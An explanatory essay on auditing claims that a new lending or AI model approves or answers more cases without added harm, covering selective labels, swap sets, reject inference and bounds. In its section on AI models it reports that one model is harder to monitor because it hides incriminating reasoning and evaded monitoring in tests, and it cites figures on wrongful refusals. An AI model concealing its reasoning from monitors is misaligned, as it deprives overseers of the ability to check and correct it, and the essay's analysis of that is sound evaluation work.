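# Auditing claims that a new model does more without added harm

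## The claim and the cases that have no track record

Organisations that make decisions in bulk sometimes replace their decision systems, as when a bank adopts a new model for scoring loan applications or an AI company releases the next version of its assistant. The developer often claims that the new system can take on cases the old one turned away or could not handle, without increasing harm. In consumer lending, a typical claim is "approves 10% more applicants at the same default rate", where a default is a loan that the borrower fails to repay. Auditing such a claim means asking what evidence supports it and which cases that evidence covers. This is difficult because nobody has handled the additional cases the new way before, so usually nobody knows how they turn out.

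The two halves of the claim need different evidence. Anyone who holds last year's applications can check "10% more applicants" by running both models on them and counting the approvals. "The same default rate" is a forecast that covers many people who never received a loan. A lender observes repayment or default only if it makes the loan, according to *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). When an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed, researchers call the problem selective labels.

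Upstart, a US company whose AI models underwrite personal loans, currently makes a version of this claim. Its *2025 Access to Credit Report* states that its model approves 41% more applicants than a "traditional" model, at annual interest rates 33% lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself, from seven inputs, and simulated both models' decisions on everyone who applied in 2025. The simulation establishes how many people each model would approve, but it equalizes risk by adjusting the traditional model's predictions rather than by counting actual defaults.

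### Four groups of applicants

Analysts who compare two scoring models usually sort applicants by how each model would decide on them. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018), a short guide from the credit bureau, defines the terms. Swap-ins are applicants the old model declined and the new one would approve. Swap-outs are applicants the old model approved and the new one would decline. Together they form the swap set, the applicants whose decisions would change.

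For example, suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants. The old system accepted 6,000 of them, of whom 240 (4%) defaulted. The new system would accept 6,600, or 10% more.

| Group | Old system | New system | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both | accepts | accepts | 5,700 | 210 (3.7%) |
| Swap-outs | accepts | declines | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Swap-ins | declines | accepts | 900 | unknown |
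| Declined by both | declines | declines | 3,100 | unknown |

Real files can have even larger gaps. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) uses data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted applicants, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. The bank has no repayment record for the other 5,780.

A net figure doesn't show how many decisions changed. The 600 extra approvals in the example come from 1,200 changed decisions. FICO's *Scoring Innovation Means More Consumer Home Loans*, a page from the US credit-score company about moving to a later version of its score, gives another example. Among borrowers who already had mortgages, 3.9% would rise above a cutoff of 680 and 2.4% would fall below it, for a net gain of 1.5%.

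The records are also lopsided, since the lender has outcomes for the swap-outs, to whom the old system lent, but none for the swap-ins. A developer can therefore use past loans to prove that the new system drops bad customers, but not that it picks up good ones. A back-test, which runs the new system on past cases with known outcomes, would show the default rate falling from 4.0% to 3.7%. That figure covers the 5,700 and omits all 900 swap-ins. The swap set analysis in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) has the same limit. The new model's riskiest tenth of car loans contained 3,561 bad loans, compared with 3,065 for a bank's existing model. This is useful evidence about which existing loans to refuse, but the data include nobody whom the lender had turned away.

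In Experian's illustration, the bad rate falls from 8.3% to 4.9% when the new model replaces the old one. Any such total must include a bad rate for the swap-ins, the applicants the old model rejected and the new one approves. The lender has no repayment records for these loans, so analysts may estimate the rate (reject inference) or report the full range of results the missing outcomes allow (worst-case bounds).

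### How many defaults "no added harm" allows

If "no added harm" means the same default rate, 4% of the 6,600 loans, or 264, can default. The applicants whom both systems accept account for 210 of those defaults, so 54 of the 900 swap-ins, or 6.0%, can default. The lender can therefore truthfully report an unchanged rate even if the swap-ins default 50% more often than the old system's customers.

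If the claim instead means the same number of defaults, the swap-ins can have at most 240 − 210 = 30 defaults, a rate of 3.3%. To stay within that limit, the people the old system declined would have to default less often than the people it accepted.

The death rate per operation can fall without a clear fall in total deaths if more operations are performed. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) covers the introduction of keyhole gallbladder removal in the state's 54 acute care hospitals. Deaths per operation fell by 33%, from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992. Over roughly the same period, the operation rate rose by 28%, and the total number of deaths did not change significantly. A hospital could still truthfully call the new method safer for each patient.

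"Nobody worse off" is stricter still. It doesn't allow any swap-in to default if they would have been better off without the loan. It also covers the swap-outs, 270 of whom repaid loans under the old system and would now get none. Those 270 make the claim false on this reading, whatever happens to the swap-ins.

All this arithmetic holds the 210 fixed, which is reasonable only if both systems offer the same terms, and they may not. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2025), in *Fintech Innovations in Banking*, found that US banks with technology partnerships gave larger credit card lines to people with low or missing credit scores. A larger line can change the outcome for a borrower whom both systems accept.

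One lender's data give a rough idea of how demanding the 6.0% limit is. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that Kreditech, a German lender, granted one sample of micro-loans without scoring the applicants, and that this sample defaulted 1.7 times as often as the loans it accepted in the ordinary way. If the same ratio held in the running example, 6.8% of all applicants, or 680 people, would default. The old system's customers account for 240 of them, which leaves 440 among the 4,000 people it declined, or 11%. The new system would have to find 900 people in that group who default at little more than half the group's rate to keep the overall default rate unchanged, and at less than a third of it to keep the number of defaults unchanged. A better model might manage this, since it is built to rank applicants. But a developer who simply gives the swap-ins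 the default rate of accepted customers is assuming that it does.

The result also depends on whose harm the audit counts. Jagtiani and colleagues point out that loans people cannot repay hurt bank shareholders, the federal safety net and taxpayers, as well as the borrower, who may go bankrupt and lose access to credit. A lender that charges the swap-ins a high enough interest rate can profit even if 90 of the 900 default, but its profit does not reduce the harm to those 90. Averages can also suggest harm to existing customers where there is none. Upstart notes that if a model keeps every existing offer unchanged and adds new applicants at the maximum interest rate, the average rate will rise although no existing customer pays more.

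One system is *strictly better* than another if it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. This definition does not specify who chooses the measures or whether they apply to totals or to individuals. If the measures are total approvals and total defaults, the new system in the example is strictly better as long as no more than 30 swap-ins default. It is not strictly better if each applicant's own position is a measure, because it drops 270 good customers.

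### Where unseen cases come from

The swap-ins are part of the unseen population, which consists of the people, requests or tasks that a system will handle in use and for which no outcomes were available when its developer tested it. A case can be unseen for several reasons, and the reason affects what an auditor can ask for.

A case may have no track record because the old system declined it. Bail is the standard example outside lending. Courts use risk tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that nobody can observe either outcome when a judge detains the defendant. Developers sometimes treat scores for declined cases as if they were outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants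 to 264 rejected ones. None scored as low-risk, and the study concludes that the results "strengthen confidence" in extending the scorecard to new populations. The results show only that the scorecard agrees with the earlier rejections. None of the 264 had a loan to repay, so the scorecard and the earlier decisions could both be wrong in the same way.

Outside records can fill part of this gap. Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* describes matching past applicants to similar loans they took from other lenders. Accuracy rose on all loans, but the gain was more than 100 times as large on loans Upstart had not previously won. This difference suggests that the earlier model had little information about those borrowers. The outside records still omit applicants whom every lender declined.

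Other cases are missing from the test data even though no system rejected them. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), by the non-profit FinRegLab, reports that in simulations of US consumer credit, approval rates were up to 4% higher with machine learning and bank-account data, "without increasing lenders' default risk". It also states that the data included too few people with little or no credit history to evaluate the effect of bank-account data on this group, which is the most likely to benefit. Because of the pandemic, the researchers followed accounts for only 12 months, so later defaults do not appear. An auditor can at least ask for more data on such cases, since the people and the accounts exist.

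The hardest cases to study in advance are those that arrive because the new system exists. They are missing from the four-group table because its 10,000 applicants came to the old system. A lender known for approving applications will attract people who had not bothered to apply before. The additional gallbladder operations in Maryland seem to be an example, since patients and surgeons who might have left a gallstone alone probably chose to operate once the operation became easier. No archive contains these cases, so evidence about them can only be collected once somebody uses the new system.

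### How a population shifts

A population shift is a difference between the cases a developer tested and the cases the system handles in use. It takes two forms, which the running example can illustrate. Suppose 5,000 of the old system's 6,000 customers had long credit histories and defaulted at a rate of 3%, while the other 1,000 had short histories and defaulted at 9%. The first group would have 150 defaults and the second 90, which add up to the 240 on record.

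In the first form, the mix of cases changes while each kind of case behaves as before. If half of the 900 swap-ins have short histories, we expect 40.5 defaults from that half and 13.5 from the rest. The total of 54 is exactly the limit for an unchanged rate. If all 900 have short histories, we expect 81 defaults. An analyst who knows the new mix can make this correction from old records.

In the second form, cases of the same kind turn out differently. Perhaps the old system accepted short-history applicants only when they had another strength, such as a long tenancy. The short-history applicants it declined might then default at 15%. With the half-and-half mix, the swap-ins would produce 13.5 plus 67.5 defaults, again 81. No reweighting of the old customers would reveal this, because the short-history customers among them defaulted at 9%. A recession has the same effect for a different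 reason.

The Maryland figures contain a shift of the first form. Patients who had the keyhole operation tended to be younger than those who had open surgery and were less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so part of the fall in deaths per operation may be due to lower-risk patients. In the study's adjusted comparison, the odds of death with the keyhole method were still about a fifth of those with open surgery.

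Shift also distorts measures of how well a model ranks cases, and the direction is hard to predict. Credit analysts often use the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random good case above a random bad one, so a Gini of 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) reports that after a change to a bank's acceptance rule, one model's Gini fell from 74% to 41% on all applicants and to 21% on accepted ones. *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring* found the opposite at another lender, where the Gini on accepted customers rose from 36% during development to 48% in use. Adjusting the development figure for the swap set brought it to 45%, so most of the apparent improvement came from a change in whom the lender accepted. In medicine, *Avoiding Biased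 Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated the use of models that flag unnecessary laboratory tests, and found that evaluating them only on patients with known outcomes made them look up to 20% worse than they were. An auditor who subtracts a fixed percentage from every reported result will therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

### The same groups in AI models

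For an AI model, a request or task takes the place of the applicant, and an answer or finished job takes the place of acceptance. Newly answered requests are the clearest swap-ins. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests and sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that cut these diversions by about 85%, and said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Like the lending claim, this one combines a count with a forecast, and an auditor cannot tell from "generally" how many harmful requests are among those newly answered. The underlying model did not change, so the audit has to cover the model together with its safeguards.

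Tasks newly done without supervision are a less obvious kind of swap-in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". In a milder example from lending, PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* reports that OppFi approved 79% of applications automatically in one quarter. Such tasks may have plenty of past outcomes, but those came from a system that included a person who could catch mistakes, and the results may differ without that person. Other tasks have no track record at all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations, which nobody would have attempted with the old models.

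Swap-outs are abilities that the new model has lost. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The same month, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models showed "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both generations respond in such conversations, so an auditor has to decide whether handling a case means answering it or answering it well. If it means answering well, a conversation that the new model handles worse counts as a swap-out, and researchers who compare models item by item call it a negative flip.

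Unlike lenders, AI developers can give both models the same prompt and grade both replies, so test results exist for all four groups. But a graded reply is only a proxy for harm, because the grader does not see what a user would have done with it. The prompts also cover only some of the requests users might make. Anthropic's standard tests of single requests, for example, cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, which do not include Swahili.

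Those tests show that whether a new model counts as "strictly better" can depend on where people use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares it with Fable 5. When developers reach the model directly, without Anthropic's standing instructions, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.01% to zero, but the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response also fell, from 96.94% to 94.67%. Anthropic calls the results mixed and says it grades conservatively. On the consumer site, wrongful refusals fell from 0.59% to 0.34%, while the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response went from 99.54% to 99.53%. The new model is strictly better there on these two measures if the auditor counts a 0.01-point difference as a tie.

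OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor because it is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. If ease of monitoring counts as one of the measures, Astra is not a Pareto improvement. The difficulty of monitoring Astra also weakens the evidence on other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may have misbehaved half as much, or part of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that is harder to spot. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, treats some of the "better aligned" behaviour as a possible warning sign. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded monitoring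 largely in tests that told it to, and that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall.

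## What statistical theory says about past records

Statisticians have studied the missing outcomes of declined cases for decades. Some of their results describe what past records can establish on their own. Others rely on an assumption about the missing outcomes, which an auditor has to judge.

### Why the outcomes are missing

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem of selective labels while advising a company that made very small loans. The company could check a machine-learning model where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it would have approved loans they had refused.

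Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the selective labels problem its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), but medical researchers had met it long before. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that predict heart attacks and related conditions from an electrocardiogram, traces the problem to a 1983 paper on "verification bias". If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, a cheaper test's accuracy among those patients can be a poor guide to its accuracy among all patients.

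How well the accepted cases represent all applicants depends on why the earlier system declined the others. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard classification to lending. Let x stand for everything on an applicant's record, y for whether the applicant would default, and a for whether the lender accepted. If the lender chose by lottery, the accepted customers would represent all applicants. If acceptance depended only on the record, then P(a | x, y) = P(a | x), and statisticians call the outcomes *missing at random*, a confusing term because the outcomes are missing for recorded reasons. In that case, among applicants with identical records, the declined ones would have defaulted as often as the accepted ones did. If acceptance also depended on something unrecorded that bears on repayment, the equation fails and the outcomes are *missing not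 at random*. Accepted and declined applicants with identical records can then have different default risks, because the lender chose between them using information that isn't in the records.

In the running example, if the records included every reason for accepting or declining applicants, the declined applicants with short histories would default at 9%, the same rate as the accepted applicants with short histories. If some reasons were missing, the rate for the declined applicants would perhaps be 15%.

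According to Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender that always follows its scorecard has only recorded reasons for its decisions, even if it changes the scorecard from time to time, provided it documents every change. They say unrecorded reasons enter when staff override the score, for instance by rejecting someone over a court judgment for debt that the scorecard doesn't include. The same happens when a lender loses access to data it used in the past, perhaps because of a new privacy rule. It is hard to tell from the data whether a lender had unrecorded reasons, because the data doesn't include them. An auditor can at least ask how often staff overrode the old system and whether the file still holds every input the system used.

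Besides recording its reasons, the lender must have accepted some applicants of every kind, a condition statisticians call overlap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only when both conditions hold. When the decision-maker saw information that the algorithm lacks, the paper obtains only a range, and only for certain measures of loss. In practice, meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A lender that never departs from a scorecard cutoff has perfectly recorded reasons but no customers below the cutoff. Human decision-makers can leave the same gap in the data if they agree with one another. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when there are no unobserved factors.

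### Bounds that assume nothing

The most cautious way to handle unknown outcomes is to consider every value they could take. In the running example, the new system accepts 5,700 applicants whom the old system also accepted, with 210 defaults, and 900 swap-ins with no record. If none of the swap-ins default, the new default rate is 210 / 6,600, or 3.2%. If all of them do, it is 1,110 / 6,600, or 16.8%. The records are consistent with any rate in between, including the claimed 4.0%.

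The width of this range is the share of swap-ins among the new system's acceptances, 900 / 6,600, or 13.6 percentage points. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. A lender with ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would have a much smaller sampling error but the same bounds, so a developer who stresses the size of a back-test is addressing only sampling error.

The bounds become more useful when turned round to give a break-even rate, the swap-in default rate above which the claim fails. The 6.0% limit in the running example is such a rate, and the general formula is:

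break-even rate = (claimed rate × new acceptances − known defaults) / swap-ins

An auditor can narrow the range by using other information about the swap-ins. Suppose the auditor assumes that their default rate is between 3.7%, the rate for customers both systems accept, and 11%, the rate that Kreditech's experience suggested for declined applicants as a whole. The new default rate then lies between 3.7% and 4.7%. These two fairly mild assumptions cut the width of the range from 13.6 points to about one, but the claim is still undecided because 4.0% lies inside the range.

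A developer needs more outcomes to prove a claim with certainty than a critic needs to disprove it. In the example, 55 defaults among the 900 swap-ins would disprove the claim of an unchanged rate, whatever happened to the other 845. To prove it, the lender would have to see 846 of them repay. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which someone reveals outcomes one at a time until the unread cases can no longer change which of two models is better. Under the paper's assumptions, about half of the outcomes can be enough for proof if someone knows which half to read, but any procedure that must always reach the exact answer ends up needing nearly all of them. Random sampling needs fewer outcomes because it allows a small chance of error.

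### Why a back-test favours the new system

Worst-case bounds apply to a claim about one system's default rate. Developers also compare how well two systems rank the same past customers, and missing cases bias that comparison as well as making it less certain. In *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, Hand and Adams (2011) showed that testing both systems on customers the old one accepted tends to favour the new one, even when the two are equally good. Their 2014 journal article of the same title discusses this bias and its importance to organisations considering replacing a scorecard.

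For example, suppose each system gives applicants only a pass or a fail. Each passes 80% of good applicants (those who would repay) and 40% of bad ones. Among good applicants, and likewise among bad ones, knowing one system's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. With 1,000 good and 1,000 bad applicants, the groups are as follows.

| Group | Good | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by both | 640 | 160 | 20% |
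| Swap-outs (passed by the old system only) | 160 | 240 | 60% |
| Swap-ins (passed by the new system only) | 160 | 240 | 60% |
| Failed by both | 40 | 360 | 90% |

The systems are equally good. Each passes 800 good and 400 bad applicants, and each has an AUC of 0.70. (A random good applicant passes while a random bad one fails in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs. The two get the same verdict in another 44%, which count half.)

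Now suppose the lender has been using the old system, so it has outcomes only for the 1,200 people that system passed. They all have the same old score, so within this group the old system can't distinguish good from bad, and its AUC falls to 0.50. The new system still passes 80% of the good applicants and 40% of the bad, so its AUC stays at 0.70. The back-test also shows the share of bad customers falling from 33% to 20%. Both improvements are illusory, because the lender sees the 240 bad customers the new system would remove but has no record of the 240 it would bring in. If the lender had used the new system for the past few years instead, the same test would have favoured the old one by the same amount.

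With ordinary numerical scores the effect is less extreme. Hand and Adams take two scores with identical bell-shaped distributions, so that neither is better in the whole population. The old system's cutoff removes everyone with a low old score, but it removes people with low new scores only to the extent that the two scores are correlated. The new score's false advantage therefore grows as the old cutoff becomes stricter and as the scores become less alike. This is a concern when assessing a model built on novel data, because its independence from its predecessor is often its selling point but also inflates its back-test results.

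Hand and Adams then demonstrate the bias on 42,000 loan records from a major UK bank, from 1994 to 1997. They shuffled the records so that changes over time would not affect the result. On 20,000 of them they built an "old" model with 6 variables and a "new" one with 15. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.37. From the other 22,000 records they selected the 80% that the old model scored best, as if the bank had used it to choose customers. They then measured both models' AUC on this selection and on all 22,000.

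| Test cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% with the best old scores | 0.633 | 0.661 |
| All 22,000 | 0.681 | 0.676 |

The new model trails by 0.005 on the full set but leads by 0.028 on the selected cases, which exclude only the worst fifth. Hand and Adams call the effect small but still misleading, and they don't present the exercise as a realistic example of how to build a scorecard. The full set is presumably made up of loans the bank had approved, so an earlier selection may affect both results. The bias depends on the cutoff and the correlation, so an auditor couldn't apply the 0.033 difference elsewhere as a standard correction.

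FICO's *Truncation Bias in Score Validations* describes the same mechanism and lists remedies. FICO has a commercial interest in the point, since its own score is the incumbent in the dispute over US mortgage lending, but the pass/fail example shows that the mechanism is real regardless. One suggested remedy is to apply an equivalent cutoff to the new score. If the old score's cutoff rejected 30% of applicants, the analyst also drops everyone below the new score's equivalent cutoff. In the pass/fail example, this leaves only the 800 people whom both systems passed, and both have an AUC of 0.50, so the comparison is fair but uninformative. FICO also notes that the remaining sample is even less like the people who will apply.

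Another suggestion is to compare two candidates on customers selected by a third, older score. This is fairer, but FICO warns that it still puts the candidate more closely correlated with the older score at a disadvantage. If a company is comparing an update of its own model with an outside rival, the update is likely to be that candidate.

The bias can also favor the existing system over the new one. *Overcoming selectivity bias in evaluating new fraud detection systems* (Hand and Crowder, 2012) explains how this happens in fraud detection. A card company closes an account when its existing system detects fraud, so a new system that would have caught the same fraud one transaction later never gets the chance. If the new system would have caught it first, the account stays open because nobody is acting on the new system's output, and the existing system gets further chances to detect the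 fraud. An auditor therefore needs to find out how the existing system's decisions affected the data before deciding which way to adjust a result.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Reject inference addresses these difficulties by estimating how the declined applicants would have behaved. The methods differ mathematically, but each needs information that the accepted loans don't contain.

*Reweighting* gives more influence to accepted customers who resemble the declined ones. If a type of applicant makes up 30% of all applications but only 10% of acceptances, each accepted customer of that type counts three times. In general, the weight is the density of a record among all applicants divided by its density among accepted ones. This correction gave 54 defaults when half of the swap-ins had short credit histories. It assumes that outcomes are missing for recorded reasons, and Kozodoi and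 colleagues point out that it can't fill regions where the lender accepted nobody, because there are no customers there to reweight. Very large weights are also a warning sign, because they make the estimate depend on a few customers, as when 12 accepted applicants stand in for 500 declined ones.

A more direct approach trains a model on accepted customers and uses its predictions to label the declined ones as good or bad. This also assumes that the reasons for each decision were recorded, and it is circular because the first model's errors enter the enlarged data as facts. An auditor should not count such labels as outcomes.

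*Parcelling* tries to allow for unrecorded reasons. The analyst sorts applicants into bands by predicted risk, takes the default rate of accepted customers in each band, and raises it by some factor for declined applicants in the same band. Suppose the swap-ins would produce 54 defaults at the accepted customers' rates. A factor of 1.25 raises this to 67.5 defaults and gives an overall default rate of 4.2%, while a factor of 1.5 raises it to 81 and gives an overall rate of 4.4%. The method works if the analyst chooses the right factor, but data on accepted loans can't show which factor is right. The estimate mostly reflects that choice, so an auditor should ask which factor the analyst used and why.

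The *Heckman selection model* tries to estimate the influence of unrecorded factors from the data. It uses two equations at once:

- the lender accepts if g(x) + u > 0
- the applicant defaults if h(x) + v > 0

Here g and h are functions of the record, and u and v stand for the unrecorded factors that affect acceptance and default, respectively. The model assumes that u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If loan officers are good at spotting hidden risks, ρ is negative, because the unrecorded factors that make acceptance likely also make default unlikely. Heckman's 1979 model was for continuous outcomes, and Meng and Schmidt adapted it in 1985 to outcomes with two values, such as default or repayment.

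In the running example, the estimated default rate among declined applicants depends heavily on ρ. The old system accepted 60% of applicants, of whom 4% defaulted. With no other information, these two figures fit ρ = 0, which implies that declined applicants would also default at 4%, and ρ = −0.5, which implies about 19%, equally well. The model estimates ρ from how default rates change along the edge of the accepted group, assuming that the normal curve continues in the same way beyond it. The estimate is much more trustworthy if some recorded factor affects acceptance but not repayment, such as which officer picked up the file. Without such a factor, the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve in a region with no data.

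*Doubly robust* methods combine reweighting with a model of the outcome, and give an unbiased estimate if either the weights or the model is correct. This is an advantage when the reasons for selection are on record. But if the lender accepted no applicants of some kind, there are no outcomes for that group to reweight or to fit a model to. Kozodoi and colleagues add that these methods average over individual loans, so they can't estimate the AUC, which depends on comparing pairs of loans.

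Kozodoi and colleagues propose an evaluation method that makes the outside information explicit. The analyst states a prior belief about each declined applicant's chance of default, repeatedly draws good and bad labels at random from those chances, and averages the model's performance across the draws, measured on accepted and declined applicants together. After testing their methods on loans that a lender had granted at random, they concluded that reject inference is "a difficult problem with modest potential to improve scorecard performance", and that correcting the evaluation was more promising than correcting the model. The result still depends on the prior, but a reader can see the prior and change it.

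Some medical researchers ask experts to estimate outcomes that were never observed. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, and then nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) compares models' predictions with the actual outcomes where these are known, and with experts' guesses for the other patients. This is better than leaving those patients out, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the withdrawal, so a model that agrees with them could be making the same mistake.

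Errors can also build up over successive versions of a system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker who keeps retraining a model on the cases the last version accepted, while the decisions influence how people behave. In one example, every version accepts only one kind of case, and all of those cases have the same outcome. The training data then contain nothing that would correct the model, which can end up arbitrarily far from one that fits the data its own use generates. A long track record can therefore be narrower evidence than it appears if each version's training data came from the version before.

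### Using the most lenient decision-maker

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between human decision-makers to avoid guessing at missing outcomes. When several judges or loan officers handle similar cases, the lenient ones accept some cases that the strict ones would have rejected, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. The method is called contraction because it starts with the cases the most lenient person accepted and shrinks that set.

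Suppose a lender assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of several officers. The most lenient officer accepts 800. A stricter officer accepts 600, of whom 24 default. To compare a model with the stricter officer, the analyst takes the lenient officer's 800 customers, removes the 200 that the model considers riskiest, and counts the defaults among the remaining 600, whose outcomes are known because they all received loans. If there are 18 defaults, the model has done better than the stricter officer at the same approval rate, since 1.8% of all applications ended in default rather than 2.4%.

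The method needs the officers to have comparable caseloads. If the lenient officer works in a prosperous district, the model gets credit for good outcomes that are due to the district. Random assignment makes caseloads comparable, and courts and lenders sometimes come close to it. Unrecorded reasons for decisions are less of a problem here than in reweighting. The lenient officer may have had private grounds for refusing 200 people, but the analyst never has to guess what would have happened to the 800 who were approved.

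The analyst can remove people from the lenient officer's list of approvals but can't add any, because nobody knows how the 200 people this officer refused would have turned out. Contraction can therefore test a model only at approval rates up to 80%. Even within that range, the test limits the model to people the officer approved, whereas a model choosing 600 people from all 1,000 might include some of the 200. If the officer had good reasons for those refusals that weren't in the records, the test makes the model look safer than it would be in use.

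To audit a claim of "10% more approvals", an auditor needs to know more than the overall approval rate. In the running example, the old system approved 60% and the new one would approve 66%. If the 60% is an average over officers who approved between 50% and 72%, the auditor can use contraction to examine the new system at 66% on the most lenient officer's files. If it came from one automated scorecard with one cutoff, contraction cannot be used because there is no lenient decision-maker. In both situations, contraction cannot assess cases that everyone refused.

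Later work combines several decision-makers' records to derive bounds. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that when their decisions are otherwise comparable, the most lenient decision-maker's records give the tightest lower bound because they leave the fewest outcomes unknown.

### Bounding the difference between two systems

An audit usually has to establish whether the new system is better than the old one, not how good each is. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that the comparison can be easier, because uncertainty about cases that both systems decline cancels out.

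One measure is total errors, which counts both people accepted who default and people declined who would have repaid. In the running example, bounding each system separately gives 480 to 4,480 errors for the new system and 240 to 4,240 for the old. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the new system could make anywhere from 3,760 fewer errors to 4,240 more.

Those extremes are impossible. To reach them, the 3,100 applicants whom both systems declined would all have to be good when the analyst assesses one system and all bad when assessing the other. Whatever those people are really like, they add the same number of errors to both sides. Once they cancel, only the swap set matters. If d of the 900 swap-ins default, the new system's errors minus the old system's are:

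d − (900 − d) + 270 − 30 = 2d − 660

The first two terms cover the swap-ins, whom the new system accepts and the old one declined. The lender knows the outcomes of the swap-outs, of whom 270 were good and 30 were bad. The difference now lies between 660 fewer errors and 1,140 more, a range of 1,800, down from 8,000.

The cancellation doesn't help with the claim in its usual form. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it gives no improvement for the success rate among accepted cases, and the default rate is one minus that rate. It doesn't help here because the 3,100 never entered the calculation. The old default rate is fully known, the new one depends only on the swap-ins, and the range of 3.2% to 16.8% is already the best available without assumptions. The cancellation does help with measures that count people wrongly turned away, which a lender needs to claim that it makes better decisions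 overall.

Such measures require the auditor to decide how bad each error is, and a report of "fewer errors" that doesn't state the weights could describe almost any outcome. With equal weights, the new system scores better as long as fewer than 330 of the 900 swap-ins default, a rate of 37% that few people would call "no added harm". The break-even point falls to 6.0%, the level that keeps the default rate unchanged, only if one default counts as much as 24 wrongly refused good customers. D'Amour notes that the two kinds of error often fall on different parties. A default harms the lender first, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant and does not appear in the lender's records.

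Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that bounds without assumptions tend to be too wide to use, even after the cancellation. Their method therefore accepts a limit on the risk of each type of declined applicant. The marginal sensitivity model can supply this limit by capping how strongly unrecorded factors could have influenced the old decisions. Under a cap of Λ (lambda), declined applicants default between 1/Λ and Λ times as often as accepted applicants with the same record. If Λ = 1, all the reasons for the old decisions are on record. Λ plays much the same role as the parcelling factor, but the analyst reports a range instead of picking one value.

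An auditor can then ask how large Λ must be before the claim could fail. Suppose a third of the 900 swap-ins have short credit histories. At the accepted customers' rates, they would produce 27 defaults and the other 600 would produce 18, for a total of 45 against a limit of 54. The claim therefore holds if unrecorded factors made declined applicants up to 20% riskier than their records suggest (Λ = 1.2), and may fail if they made them riskier than that. If half have short histories, the expected total is already 54, so the claim may fail if unrecorded factors added any risk. Past records can't show the true Λ, but the auditor can use the break-even value to work out how much the old system's staff would have to have known for the claim to fail.

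Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for a programme of extra care. The existing policy combined an algorithm's risk score with doctors' judgment, and the new policy used the algorithm alone. The researchers measured how reliable each policy was when it left a patient out. Under the sensitivity model, the separate bounds showed which policy was better only for patients aged 65 and over, but the bounds on the difference showed that the algorithm alone was worse in every group except white patients under 65. The records were a synthetic copy made to protect privacy, and the researchers don't present the result as a verdict on the real programme.

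A randomised trial can remove even more of the uncertainty. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that if chance decides which of two systems handles each case, the difference in their error rates can be calculated exactly, although neither error rate can. Random assignment gives the two groups about the same number of good applicants, G. A system's wrongful refusals equal G minus the good applicants it accepted, so subtracting one system's total from the other's cancels the unknown G. This requires that both systems' decisions take effect. The researchers can only put bounds on the performance of an AI that never decided any cases.

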